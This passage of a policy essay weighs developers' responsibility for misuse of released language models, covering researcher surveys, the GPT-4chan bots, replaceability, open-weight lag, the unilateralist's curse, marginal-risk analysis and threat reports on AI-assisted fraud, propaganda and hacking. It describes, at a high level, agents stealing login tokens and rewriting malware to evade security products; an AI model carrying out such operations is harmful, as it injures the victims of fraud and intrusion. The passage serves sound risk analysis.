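Leaving the whole burden on individual engineers would be unfair, though. A junior researcher who improves the training code may have no say in the release and no way to judge its effects. Ehni treats scientists' duties over dual-use research as "imperfect" duties in Kant's sense, which leave room for judgment about when and how to fulfil them. He wants institutions set up by the scientific community to take over as much of the burden as possible. For a language model, the obvious institution is the company. It can decide which team tests for misuse, who reads the results, and who can stop a release. If it assigns these tasks to nobody, both the company and the managers who could have assigned them are at fault.

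### What language researchers believed in 2022

Researchers who build language systems lean towards the view that developers share the responsibility, though not overwhelmingly. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. The survey received 480 complete responses. The reported results cover the 327 respondents in its target group, who had each co-authored at least two recent publications of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society.

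In one survey, 59% of respondents who took a side agreed that developers act unethically if they build a system that people can easily use for harm and then release it to the public. Respondents also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, and their average guess was 57%, so they knew the field was divided.

Women agreed more often than men (74% against 53%). Women were also much more likely to call the carbon footprint of large models a major concern (78% against 51%), so the gap may reflect a broader difference in views on the field's ethics rather than one specific to misuse.

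Michael and colleagues admit that the statement is vague. The answer depends on how easily people can misuse the system and how the developer releases it. Someone who agreed with the statement could still have published Gopher if they thought the model was hard to misuse. The sample is also limited. It covers about 5% of the researchers who qualified, 58% of the respondents were based in the United States, and more of them heard about the survey through Twitter than any other way.

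Only 41% agreed that governments should regulate the development and use of language systems. Some respondents must therefore think that a careless release is wrong without wanting governments to regulate it. This position is coherent, since a moral duty need not be a legal one, but it relies on the profession to enforce its own standards.

The profession's written standard is milder than the survey statement. Under the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code of ethics, which the ACL has adopted, computing professionals should consider whether the results of their work "will be used in socially responsible ways". A developer could meet this requirement by thinking hard about misuse and then publishing the model anyway. The requirement matches the least controversial duty that Kuhlau and colleagues accepted.

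Many researchers do less than their stated beliefs suggest. *Thorny Roses* (2023) reports on another survey from the spring of 2022, in which 77% of participants called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Of the participants, 31.8% took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. Most did not feel that their institutions supported them adequately, which is some evidence for Ehni's view that individuals can't carry the duty alone.

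### GPT-4chan

While both surveys were open, the field had a real case to argue about. On 3 June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher who explains AI papers on YouTube, released a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had started with EleutherAI's GPT-J and, according to The Gradient, fine-tuned it on an existing public dataset from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reports that the data contained 134.5 million posts from three and a half years. Kilcher then had bots post the model's output on the board as if they were people. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

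The critics blamed Kilcher. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, compared the project to a medical experiment without consent, and described its plan as posting 30,000 discriminatory comments on a public forum with many underage users. The Next Web also quoted Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, who thought the bot might have "pushed somebody over the edge in their worldview". More than 200 people signed a petition calling Kilcher's deployment of the model irresponsible, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* They included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Sam Bowman, who co-wrote the NLP survey.

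Kilcher did not take the criticism very seriously. He described the project to a reporter as a "prank and light-hearted trolling", a remark The Algorithmic Bridge repeated. According to *Automated Trolling*, he wrote on Twitter that "AI Ethics people" were just mad that he had "Rick rolled them", or tricked them with an internet joke. His more serious defence was that GPT-4chan did better than similar models on a test of truthfulness.

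Hugging Face also had to explain why it had not removed the model. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company had decided to keep it after much internal debate, on two conditions that the AI Incident Database quotes. The documentation and the video had to warn clearly about the model's problems, and the website's tool for trying the model had to stay off. He thought researchers could learn something from testing it.

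The considerations that make complicity greater or smaller help to explain why the critics chose the target they did.

| | What they contributed | What they could foresee | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EleutherAI | The general-purpose model | That somebody would misuse it | Research on AI safety |
| Kilcher | The tuning, the bots and the published result | What the bots would write, and where | A prank, by his own account |
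| Hugging Face | A place to download the tuned model | What the model would write | Research on its limits and risks |

Kilcher knew the most, was closest to the harm and made the decisions that turned a general model into a source of abuse. Someone who holds that misuse is never the developer's responsibility would also blame him, so the criticism of the bots isn't evidence for either view over the other.

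Anyone who downloaded GPT-4chan to harass people would have been making a free choice, yet Oakden-Rayner objected to the model's release as well as to the bots, and Hugging Face felt it had to justify hosting it. People evidently hold a supplier responsible when a model's most obvious use is harmful. Oakden-Rayner, Ring and the petitioners complained about Kilcher's project, not about EleutherAI, whose model had many other uses. However, The Algorithmic Bridge introduced the story under the heading "When open source goes wrong".

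Critics also blamed Kilcher partly because he was easy to find. He had announced what he did in a video under his own name. If he had been anonymous, they might have blamed EleutherAI instead. His anonymity would have been a poor reason to blame EleutherAI more, because it would have known and done the same things when it published GPT-J.

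## If others will build the same model, does withholding it matter?

A developer that accepts a duty of care may still doubt that withholding a model does any good. If another group publishes an equally capable model next month, the swindler can use that one, and the pensioners get the same letters. This is the replaceability argument, the claim that an act matters little because someone else would have done the same. It depends on a prediction about what other developers will do and when, and past copies of models give some idea of how reliable such predictions are.

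### Copying GPT-2 and GPT-3

Jeremy Howard expected others to need at least a couple of months to copy GPT-2, and the first full-size public copy took six months. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published it in late August 2019. They used about $50,000 of cloud computing that Google had given them, which matched Howard's first estimate of the cost. OpenAI did not release the full-size original until November.

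Other groups could probably have published a copy of GPT-2 sooner than they did. By August, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and none had released a full-size version. Hugging Face and the GROVER team withheld their largest models. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, about the size of models already public. A forecast based only on the number of groups able to copy GPT-2 would have predicted a public copy too early.

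Connor Leahy, who decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, found that it was much worse than the original. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed its paper as closely as he could. On a standard test of how well a model predicts Wikipedia text, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 18.7 and his model scored 43.8. He blamed differences in the training settings and thought they would be easy to fix. Even so, he worried that someone could use his weights as a shortcut to a better model.

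Researchers disagreed about whether delaying GPT-2's release had been useful. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the delay had helped because the work was so easy to replicate, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Cohen argued that the delay slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, since such models were the best tools for identifying the text they generated.

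GPT-3 was much harder to copy. OpenAI described it in May 2020, and the first downloadable model of the same size, Meta's OPT-175B, came out two years later. EleutherAI started writing its GPT-NeoX code in December 2020 and by February 2022 had finished a model with about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters.

A researcher who compared nine models of this kind estimated that EleutherAI would have saved about two months, with a 90% range of one to six months, if OpenAI had published its training code. Meta, which had more experienced engineers, would have saved about two weeks. EleutherAI was delayed roughly another four weeks because it lacked a large enough collection of training text. The training settings that OpenAI did publish probably saved a developer copying the model about 8% of the computing, or $440,000 for a model like GPT-3. These are one person's guesses, but the savings are all small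 compared with the two years that the copies took.

OpenAI barely slowed other builders by keeping its code private. But by keeping the weights private, it delayed people who only wanted to use such a model without OpenAI monitoring them by about two years. EleutherAI's claim that the GPT-3 paper caused most of the harm is therefore more plausible for builders than for users, who include most scammers.

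Gopher's case looks similar. The first downloadable general-purpose model to match it was probably LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023 and which leaked about a week later. The largest LLaMA scored 63.4% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. If DeepMind had released Gopher's weights when it announced the model, the public would have had a model of this quality almost 15 months earlier.

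Withholding a model can affect what other developers do, so a developer can't assume their plans are fixed. Meta's researchers complained in their paper on OPT-175B that restricted access was holding back research, and BigScience said it was releasing BLOOM to change the status quo. Both were partly reacting to companies that had kept their models closed. Other developers instead imitated OpenAI's caution, first by releasing their own models in stages and later by offering access through APIs.

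### How far behind open-weight models are in 2026

The wait is now much shorter. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day when a publicly available closed model had reached its score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

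Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025. It counted an open model as having caught up when the older closed model was no longer significantly better. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the lag would be six months.

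Leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking in July, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for October 2026.

The true gap may well be longer. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. In a comparison across 17 tests, the gap was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The figures also exclude models that leading companies have built but not released.

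A lag of the same length can matter more as models improve. DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that no one used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models from 2026, can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. With models that capable, people can do a lot of good or harm during a four-month lag.

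A developer also cannot judge how much its own decision matters from the gap between open and closed models. When Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had been available for almost four weeks. If Amazon had withheld Ergo, a scammer could have downloaded Kimi instead. Amazon can therefore make a good case that its release added little to the danger, unless Ergo is unusually good at something harmful.

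Anthropic could not make this argument about Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest public model on Raschka's index. If it published the weights, everyone could download a model well ahead of any they can download now. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, is in between. Without K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December would have been at most 84 days further behind the frontier, because Ergo was available. So the replaceability argument is weaker the further a developer is ahead of others.

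### Why it gets easier to catch up

A group that copies a model later can usually do so more cheaply. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the computing needed for a given level of ability falls. They assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is the amount of computing used to train it, k is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the training methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. To keep C constant while b rises, a developer can reduce log F by 0.297/0.168 each year, which divides the computing by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

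At that rate, a model that takes $60 million of computing to train today would take $10 million next year and $1.7 million the year after. At first only a few large companies could afford to copy it, but within two years many universities and start-ups could. The estimate is very uncertain, though. Ho and colleagues' results ranged from no reduction to a 50-fold one, depending on the family of models.

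The price of using a model matters more to a scammer than the price of training one, and the price of using one has fallen even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

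Developers can also save effort by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports increasingly sophisticated distillation of American models, based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. Distillation may help explain how laboratories with little computing power keep up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu combined.

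Sources disagree about how well models distilled without permission perform. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that they do not match the original's full performance and only appear comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as an example.

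Withholding a model protects it from distillation better than hosting it does. A rival can pose as a customer of a hosted model, collect its answers and train another model on them. Nobody outside DeepMind could do this with Gopher, because the company kept the model to itself. A developer that wants to delay copies for as long as possible should therefore keep its model in-house and say little about how it works.

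### George's job

The philosopher Bernard Williams described the best-known case of replaceability in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a debate with J. J. C. Smart. George is a chemist in poor health who has small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the research will go on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to another man who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

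Utilitarians judge acts by how much well-being they produce, so they should apparently tell George to accept. His family would have an income, and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought this was at least not obviously right. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, and Williams argued that it is an attack on his integrity to demand that he drop it whenever other people's plans change which act would produce the most well-being.

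An engineer who thinks it wrong to publish a dangerous model could refuse to help on grounds of conscience. This objection is less persuasive from a company, which has no conscience of its own to protect. People can more reasonably ask how its decision will affect everyone else.

Jonathan Glover discussed this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. At first each bandit steals one bowl. Later, troubled by this, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that we should count each bandit's share of the total harm, even if nobody could notice that share by itself.

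This is a good answer to developers who each release a model slightly better than the last. Each release may add too little to notice, but ten of them together give swindlers a much better tool. The answer does not apply to a developer whose release changes nothing because an identical model would have appeared anyway.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two gunmen who shoot the same man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference, given what the other did, but Parfit thought they had both acted wrongly because together they killed him. A developer that releases a model first has a weaker excuse than either gunman, because no one else has released an equivalent model yet and they may never do so.

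George's situation also differs from a developer's because only one chemist can have the job, so by taking it he keeps out the more enthusiastic man. A developer that publishes a model doesn't stop others from publishing theirs, so it can't claim to be preventing something worse unless its release discourages them. Sam Altman hoped for that effect when he proposed a small open model in 2022.

### What a four-month delay is worth

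Suppose a developer has finished a model, and if it withholds the weights, another group will publish an equally good model in four months. After that, the world is the same either way. Publishing now therefore adds four months of both misuse and legitimate use.

With invented figures, suppose that honest users would gain $10 million a month from the model and that swindlers would take $6 million a month from their victims. Publishing now is worth 4 × 10 − 4 × 6 = $16 million. If the swindlers took $12 million a month, it would be worth −$8 million. In general, if b is the monthly benefit, h the monthly harm and t the delay in months, the value of publishing now is

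t × (b − h).

If it would be wrong to publish a model that nobody else was going to build, it is still wrong when somebody else will publish the same model in four months, though less seriously. The shorter the delay, the less difference publishing makes. If there is no delay, it makes no difference, which is a reason to be indifferent. The replaceability argument therefore can't favour release unless the developer adds a further premise.

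The developer could add that the model does more good than harm. That would justify publishing it, but then it doesn't matter what other developers do.

The developer could add that if releasing and withholding are otherwise equally good, its own gain in customers, recruits or prestige favors release. George's salary plays the same role in Williams's story. This reasoning is valid if the delay is close to zero, but a company that profits from publishing first has an obvious motive to believe that others are about to publish.

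A better premise is that good and bad users would face different delays. Publishing is then worth t₁ × b − t₂ × h, where b and h are the monthly benefit and harm, and t₁ and t₂ are the months that good and bad users would otherwise wait. EleutherAI's argument about the most dangerous 1% of actors relies on a similar premise. If researchers would otherwise wait 24 months and propagandists one month, then publishing is worth 24 × 10 − 1 × 12 = $228 million, even though the monthly harm of $12 million exceeds the monthly benefit of $10 million. Cohen's point about countermeasures has the same form. The premise fails for ordinary fraud, because swindlers would have to wait about as long as researchers.

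The calculation also assumes that all months are much the same. AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as preparation time for defenders who already have access to the best closed models. Defenders can use that time to repair software, as in Project Glasswing, so a four-month delay may prevent more than four months' worth of harm. The benefits can also build up, since researchers who start four months earlier may stay ahead.

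Finally, the developer has to guess how long the delay would be. Epoch AI found that the gap between American and Chinese models had ranged from four to 14 months since 2023. Suppose there is a 70% chance that someone will publish an equal model in four months and a 30% chance that nobody will for two years. The expected delay is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 24 = 10 months, two and a half times the most likely delay. Waiting can therefore still do considerable good or harm even if someone else will probably publish an equal model soon.

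### When any one developer can release

Even if most developers would withhold a dangerous model, one may misjudge it and release it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several people can each take an action alone, and each must estimate whether it would do more good than harm. Their estimates will differ, and the person who acts will usually be the one with the most favourable estimate. The more people there are, the more likely that at least one is badly mistaken.

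Suppose ten developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is then 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. To reduce that chance to 10%, each developer would need an error rate of about 1%.

Several groups held back from releasing a copy of GPT-2, but one pair of graduates, Gokaslan and Cohen, was enough to make a full-size copy public. They may well have been right that it was harmless, but the other groups' restraint would not have prevented the release even if the pair had been wrong.

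Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position give weight to the group's judgment instead of acting on their own. They could talk to one another first or agree to follow a vote. Someone who can't consult the others can assume that everyone else has declined to publish, since only then would their own decision to publish matter, and ask whether publishing still looks right.

Suppose three developers have the same model, which is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and each independently judges a model's safety correctly nine times out of ten. One thinks the model is safe and the other two think it is dangerous. The odds that it is safe are 9 × 1/9 × 1/9, or one to nine, so the developer that thinks the model is safe should put the chance at 10%, however confident it was before hearing from the others. Leahy did roughly what Bostrom and colleagues recommend when he announced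 his plans, asked people to argue with him and then changed his mind.

A developer need not always give way to its peers, because they may have withheld their models for reasons other than danger. Companies that sell hosted access would often keep their weights private even if they thought publishing them was safe, so a smaller developer can learn little about the risk from that choice. Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos Preview off the market is better evidence of danger, because the company gave up sales. The developer should try to find out what danger, if any, the others saw, and should publish against their advice only if it can explain where they went wrong.

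The 65% figure also depends on the ten developers making mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same safety test and the test has a flaw, they will tend to be wrong together. In the extreme case, where they all make the same judgment, the chance that at least one publishes falls to 10%. If half of each developer's risk of error comes from a shared flaw and the other half is independent, the chance is about 45%. Agreement among nine developers is also weaker evidence if they all ran the same test than if each ran its own.

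Differences in temperament among developers increase the danger. If nine developers each have a 5% chance of error and the tenth has a 55% chance, the average is still 10%, but the chance that somebody publishes rises to 72%.

Independence also fails when developers try to anticipate one another. Each of the ten can calculate a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine will publish. If each then publishes a model it believes to be dangerous because somebody else probably will, the model is certain to come out. They could avoid this by talking to each other, as some developers did in 2019. OpenAI found such conversations difficult because people had to speak candidly about unreleased systems and often did not know whom to approach at another organisation.

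## How much misuse has followed from releases?

Whether a developer should publish a model now or wait depends partly on how much harm the model would cause each month. Total losses from fraud or hacking do not measure that harm, because most of them would occur without the model.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step method for estimating the *marginal risk* of an open-weight release, based on how computer-security specialists analyse threats. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and older tools such as web search. For example, a developer who wants to publish a model that writes good letters, and is worried about fraud against pensioners, would estimate how much more of this fraud the release would make possible.

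1. *Identify the threat.* The developer names the misuse, the people likely to attempt it and their resources. Here, small gangs send begging letters, and they can afford a good computer but not a data centre.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* Gangs already cheat pensioners with letters they write themselves or with other models.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Spam filters, banks that question odd transfers and laws against fraud all stop some of it.
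4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* The developer asks what the gangs could do with the new model that they can't do now, and whether the existing defences would stop it. A spam filter may catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a program wrote it.
5. *Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.* Banks and filters may adapt, perhaps with the help of the same model.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions*, for example that the model will remain expensive to run.

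Suppose, using invented figures, that pensioners would lose $100 million a year to this fraud if there were no language models. They lose $118 million with the tools already available, and would lose $120 million after the new release. The release accounts for $2 million of the $20 million increase. The other $18 million is due to earlier models, and pensioners would still lose it if the developer withheld this one.

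A release's marginal risk depends heavily on what else is available. Suppose the companies that host models get better at catching swindlers, and losses fall from $118 million to $108 million. The same release might then bring losses back to almost $120 million, because it gives swindlers a model that nobody monitors. Its marginal risk would rise from $2 million to almost $12 million. Small additions can also accumulate, as in Glover's story of the bandits and the beans. Ten releases that each add $2 million would cost pensioners $20 million a year.

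Kapoor and colleagues used the six steps to check seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. Stanford HAI, a research institute, calls one MIT study a cautionary tale because it did not compare the risks of open models with those of closed models or web search. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it can't show by itself that open models have increased it.

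They also worked through two cases of their own, with opposite results. They found a considerable marginal risk from image generators used to make fake sexual pictures of real people. People had long been able to make such pictures with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with older methods. But a person with no special skill can now make them on a laptop with an open model that someone else has already tuned, and there were already many victims.

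Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from open models to be low for software that searches automatically for security flaws. Attackers already had other tools, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no criminals who had successfully used open models for this. They assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. That was reasonable in February 2024, but the analysis needs to be redone after Claude Mythos Preview.

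The method alone can't determine whether a developer should publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't compare the benefits of a release with the risks, and that it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### What OpenAI saw in 2019

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it wrote that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing the model's potential for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for either and no actual cases. This covered a short period, since the second-largest version and Gokaslan and Cohen's copy of the largest had both been public for less than three months.

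OpenAI admitted that it could not know about every threat. It correctly expected misuse to become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent.

### Fraud and propaganda

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish regular reports on people they have caught misusing their hosted models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a gang, very likely in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist passed the men on to staff on Telegram, who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men to pay for a series of "tasks". The gang also had ChatGPT write daily reports with an estimate of how much it could still take from each victim. Judging by its own messages, the gang was dealing with hundreds of people at a time and making thousands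 of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

Another group, also probably in Cambodia, posed as lawyers who could recover money that people had lost to fraud. It used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, and sometimes to forge documents such as a New York bar membership card. The FBI issued a public alert about the scam, and its officials warned that the group was targeting elderly people. The alert is good evidence that the scam was real, but it does not show how much ChatGPT helped, since the group could have used a human translator or an ordinary translation program.

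OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already observed that such groups were fitting AI into their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. That suggests the marginal risk per scam is modest. But if AI halves the staff a scam needs, a gang can run two with the same people, and OpenAI keeps finding more gangs. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported in August 2026 on another Cambodian operation, which ran investment, police impersonation and romance scams.

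Outsiders can at least see how far posts spread in influence operations, which try to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI found that some posts from one AI-generated batch got tens of thousands of views while others got almost none. It thought the main reason was the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 false stories for rural voters. Anthropic found videos matching this output on several channels, but no evidence that they reached a wider audience.

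A much more successful operation barely used AI for its content. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to Russians who ran a fake research centre in Latin America. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, but the operators had mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Much of what the centre published seemed to be original research by local employees, who did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). By contrast, a Russian campaign built around a supposed expert community in Israel appears to have reached fairly small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign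 from Russia* (2026).

Propagandists seem to lack audiences rather than text, so a better text generator is most useful to those who already have an audience. For example, staff of Russian state media used Claude for editorial work, and Anthropic judged that Claude let them produce as much as a whole team of trained editors normally would.

### Hacking

The evidence that AI has made a difference is stronger for hacking. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products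 and rewrite any that the products recognised.

Anthropic concludes that single operators have sustained campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. If so, the marginal risk is large, because it is measured against what the same people could do before. But Anthropic drew this conclusion from the cases it investigated, without a comparison group of hackers without AI.

Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560, used AI to make tools for attacks, such as malicious software. This figure covers only accounts Anthropic caught, so it doesn't measure how many customers are hackers or how many of the world's attacks involve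 AI.

A developer that hosts its model may still not know who is using it. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers.

### Where open-weight models appear

Nearly all of these cases involve hosted models. Open-weight models appear mostly when someone who uses them also has an account with OpenAI or Anthropic.

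One such person, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help, as one would expect from the replaceability argument. The reports also described a much larger effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models, especially Chinese ones, running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI learned about these local models only because the user had ChatGPT edit the reports.

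Anthropic similarly found that someone it believes to be a defence researcher in China had used Claude to build software for jamming radars and choosing which air defences to suppress first. This person had connected the software to a self-hosted model on an internal network.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

An experiment can measure how well people do without the model, which threat reports leave out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

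Each participant worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The five tasks modeled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

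Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount on any single task either, although 68.8% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any one model.

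This null result makes a very large benefit to novices unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 monitored steps.

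The result is weak evidence about later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill with them are improving. They did not test experts, who can recognise a wrong answer, or ask participants to set up a laboratory or obtain the materials. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its 2025 models had clearly been unable to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer say this of its current models.

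### Why the record is hard to read

A pensioner who receives a begging letter can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one, and usually her bank and the police can't either. Naushad UzZaman, a co-founder of Blackbird.AI, said in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* that there was no reliable way to detect machine-written text and probably never would be. Investigators therefore tend to find misuse through the account used to generate the text.

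People who use an open-weight model may not have an account with the developer, and the developer usually can't see what they do with their copies. But Kapoor and colleagues mention that if people use the model through a specialist hosting company, the developer might arrange some monitoring with that company.

This makes any comparison between hosted and open-weight models misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 gangs use hosted models and 100 use downloaded ones. The hosting companies catch 40 of the first group, and happen to find five of the second because those gangs also have hosted accounts. The published record would show eight times as many gangs using hosted models, although the true numbers are equal.

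Even a company that can see the requests may not recognise them as misuse. Anthropic found that a Russian buyer of military goods had sent requests for price quotations and lists of suppliers, and each request looked mundane by itself. When people divide their work among models from different developers, each developer sees only part of it.

The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found, so nobody can estimate total misuse by counting them. It reports finding no malicious hacking with its Fable and Mythos models and attributes this partly to their safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, and it would also have found nothing if hackers had evaded detection.

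OpenAI had a different interest at stake in June 2026, when it published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. One of the two campaigns, which it traced to China, produced comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it benefits if people associate that complaint with foreign propaganda. The finding may well be true, but outsiders can't examine the account records behind it.

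### Does a quiet record show that release is safe?

People who favour open release sometimes argue that releasing capable models is safe because developers have published many of them and no disaster has followed. EleutherAI made this argument about GPT-3.

This is fairly good evidence about common harms. If a release had raised fraud losses from $118 million to $180 million, banks would have noticed, even if they could not trace any letter to the model. They would probably not have noticed a rise to $120 million, because losses vary by more than $2 million from year to year.

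The record so far is poor evidence about rare, severe harms. If open release had a 1% chance each year of leading to a catastrophe, the chance of five years without one would be 0.99^5, or about 95%, so we should expect a record with no catastrophe even though the danger is real. Five such years are barely enough to rule out an annual chance of 45%, since 0.55^5 is about 5%. Evidence from the early years also becomes less relevant as models improve, because GPT-2 could not have helped anyone make a weapon.

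But someone who fears a rare disaster should still explain how it would happen and roughly how likely it is. Otherwise the same argument would count against publishing almost anything, including GPT-2.

### A cost of 100,000 lives a year

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, considers open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimates that releasing them would kill perhaps 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where only closed models with good safeguards had this ability. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic, and in most years nobody would die.

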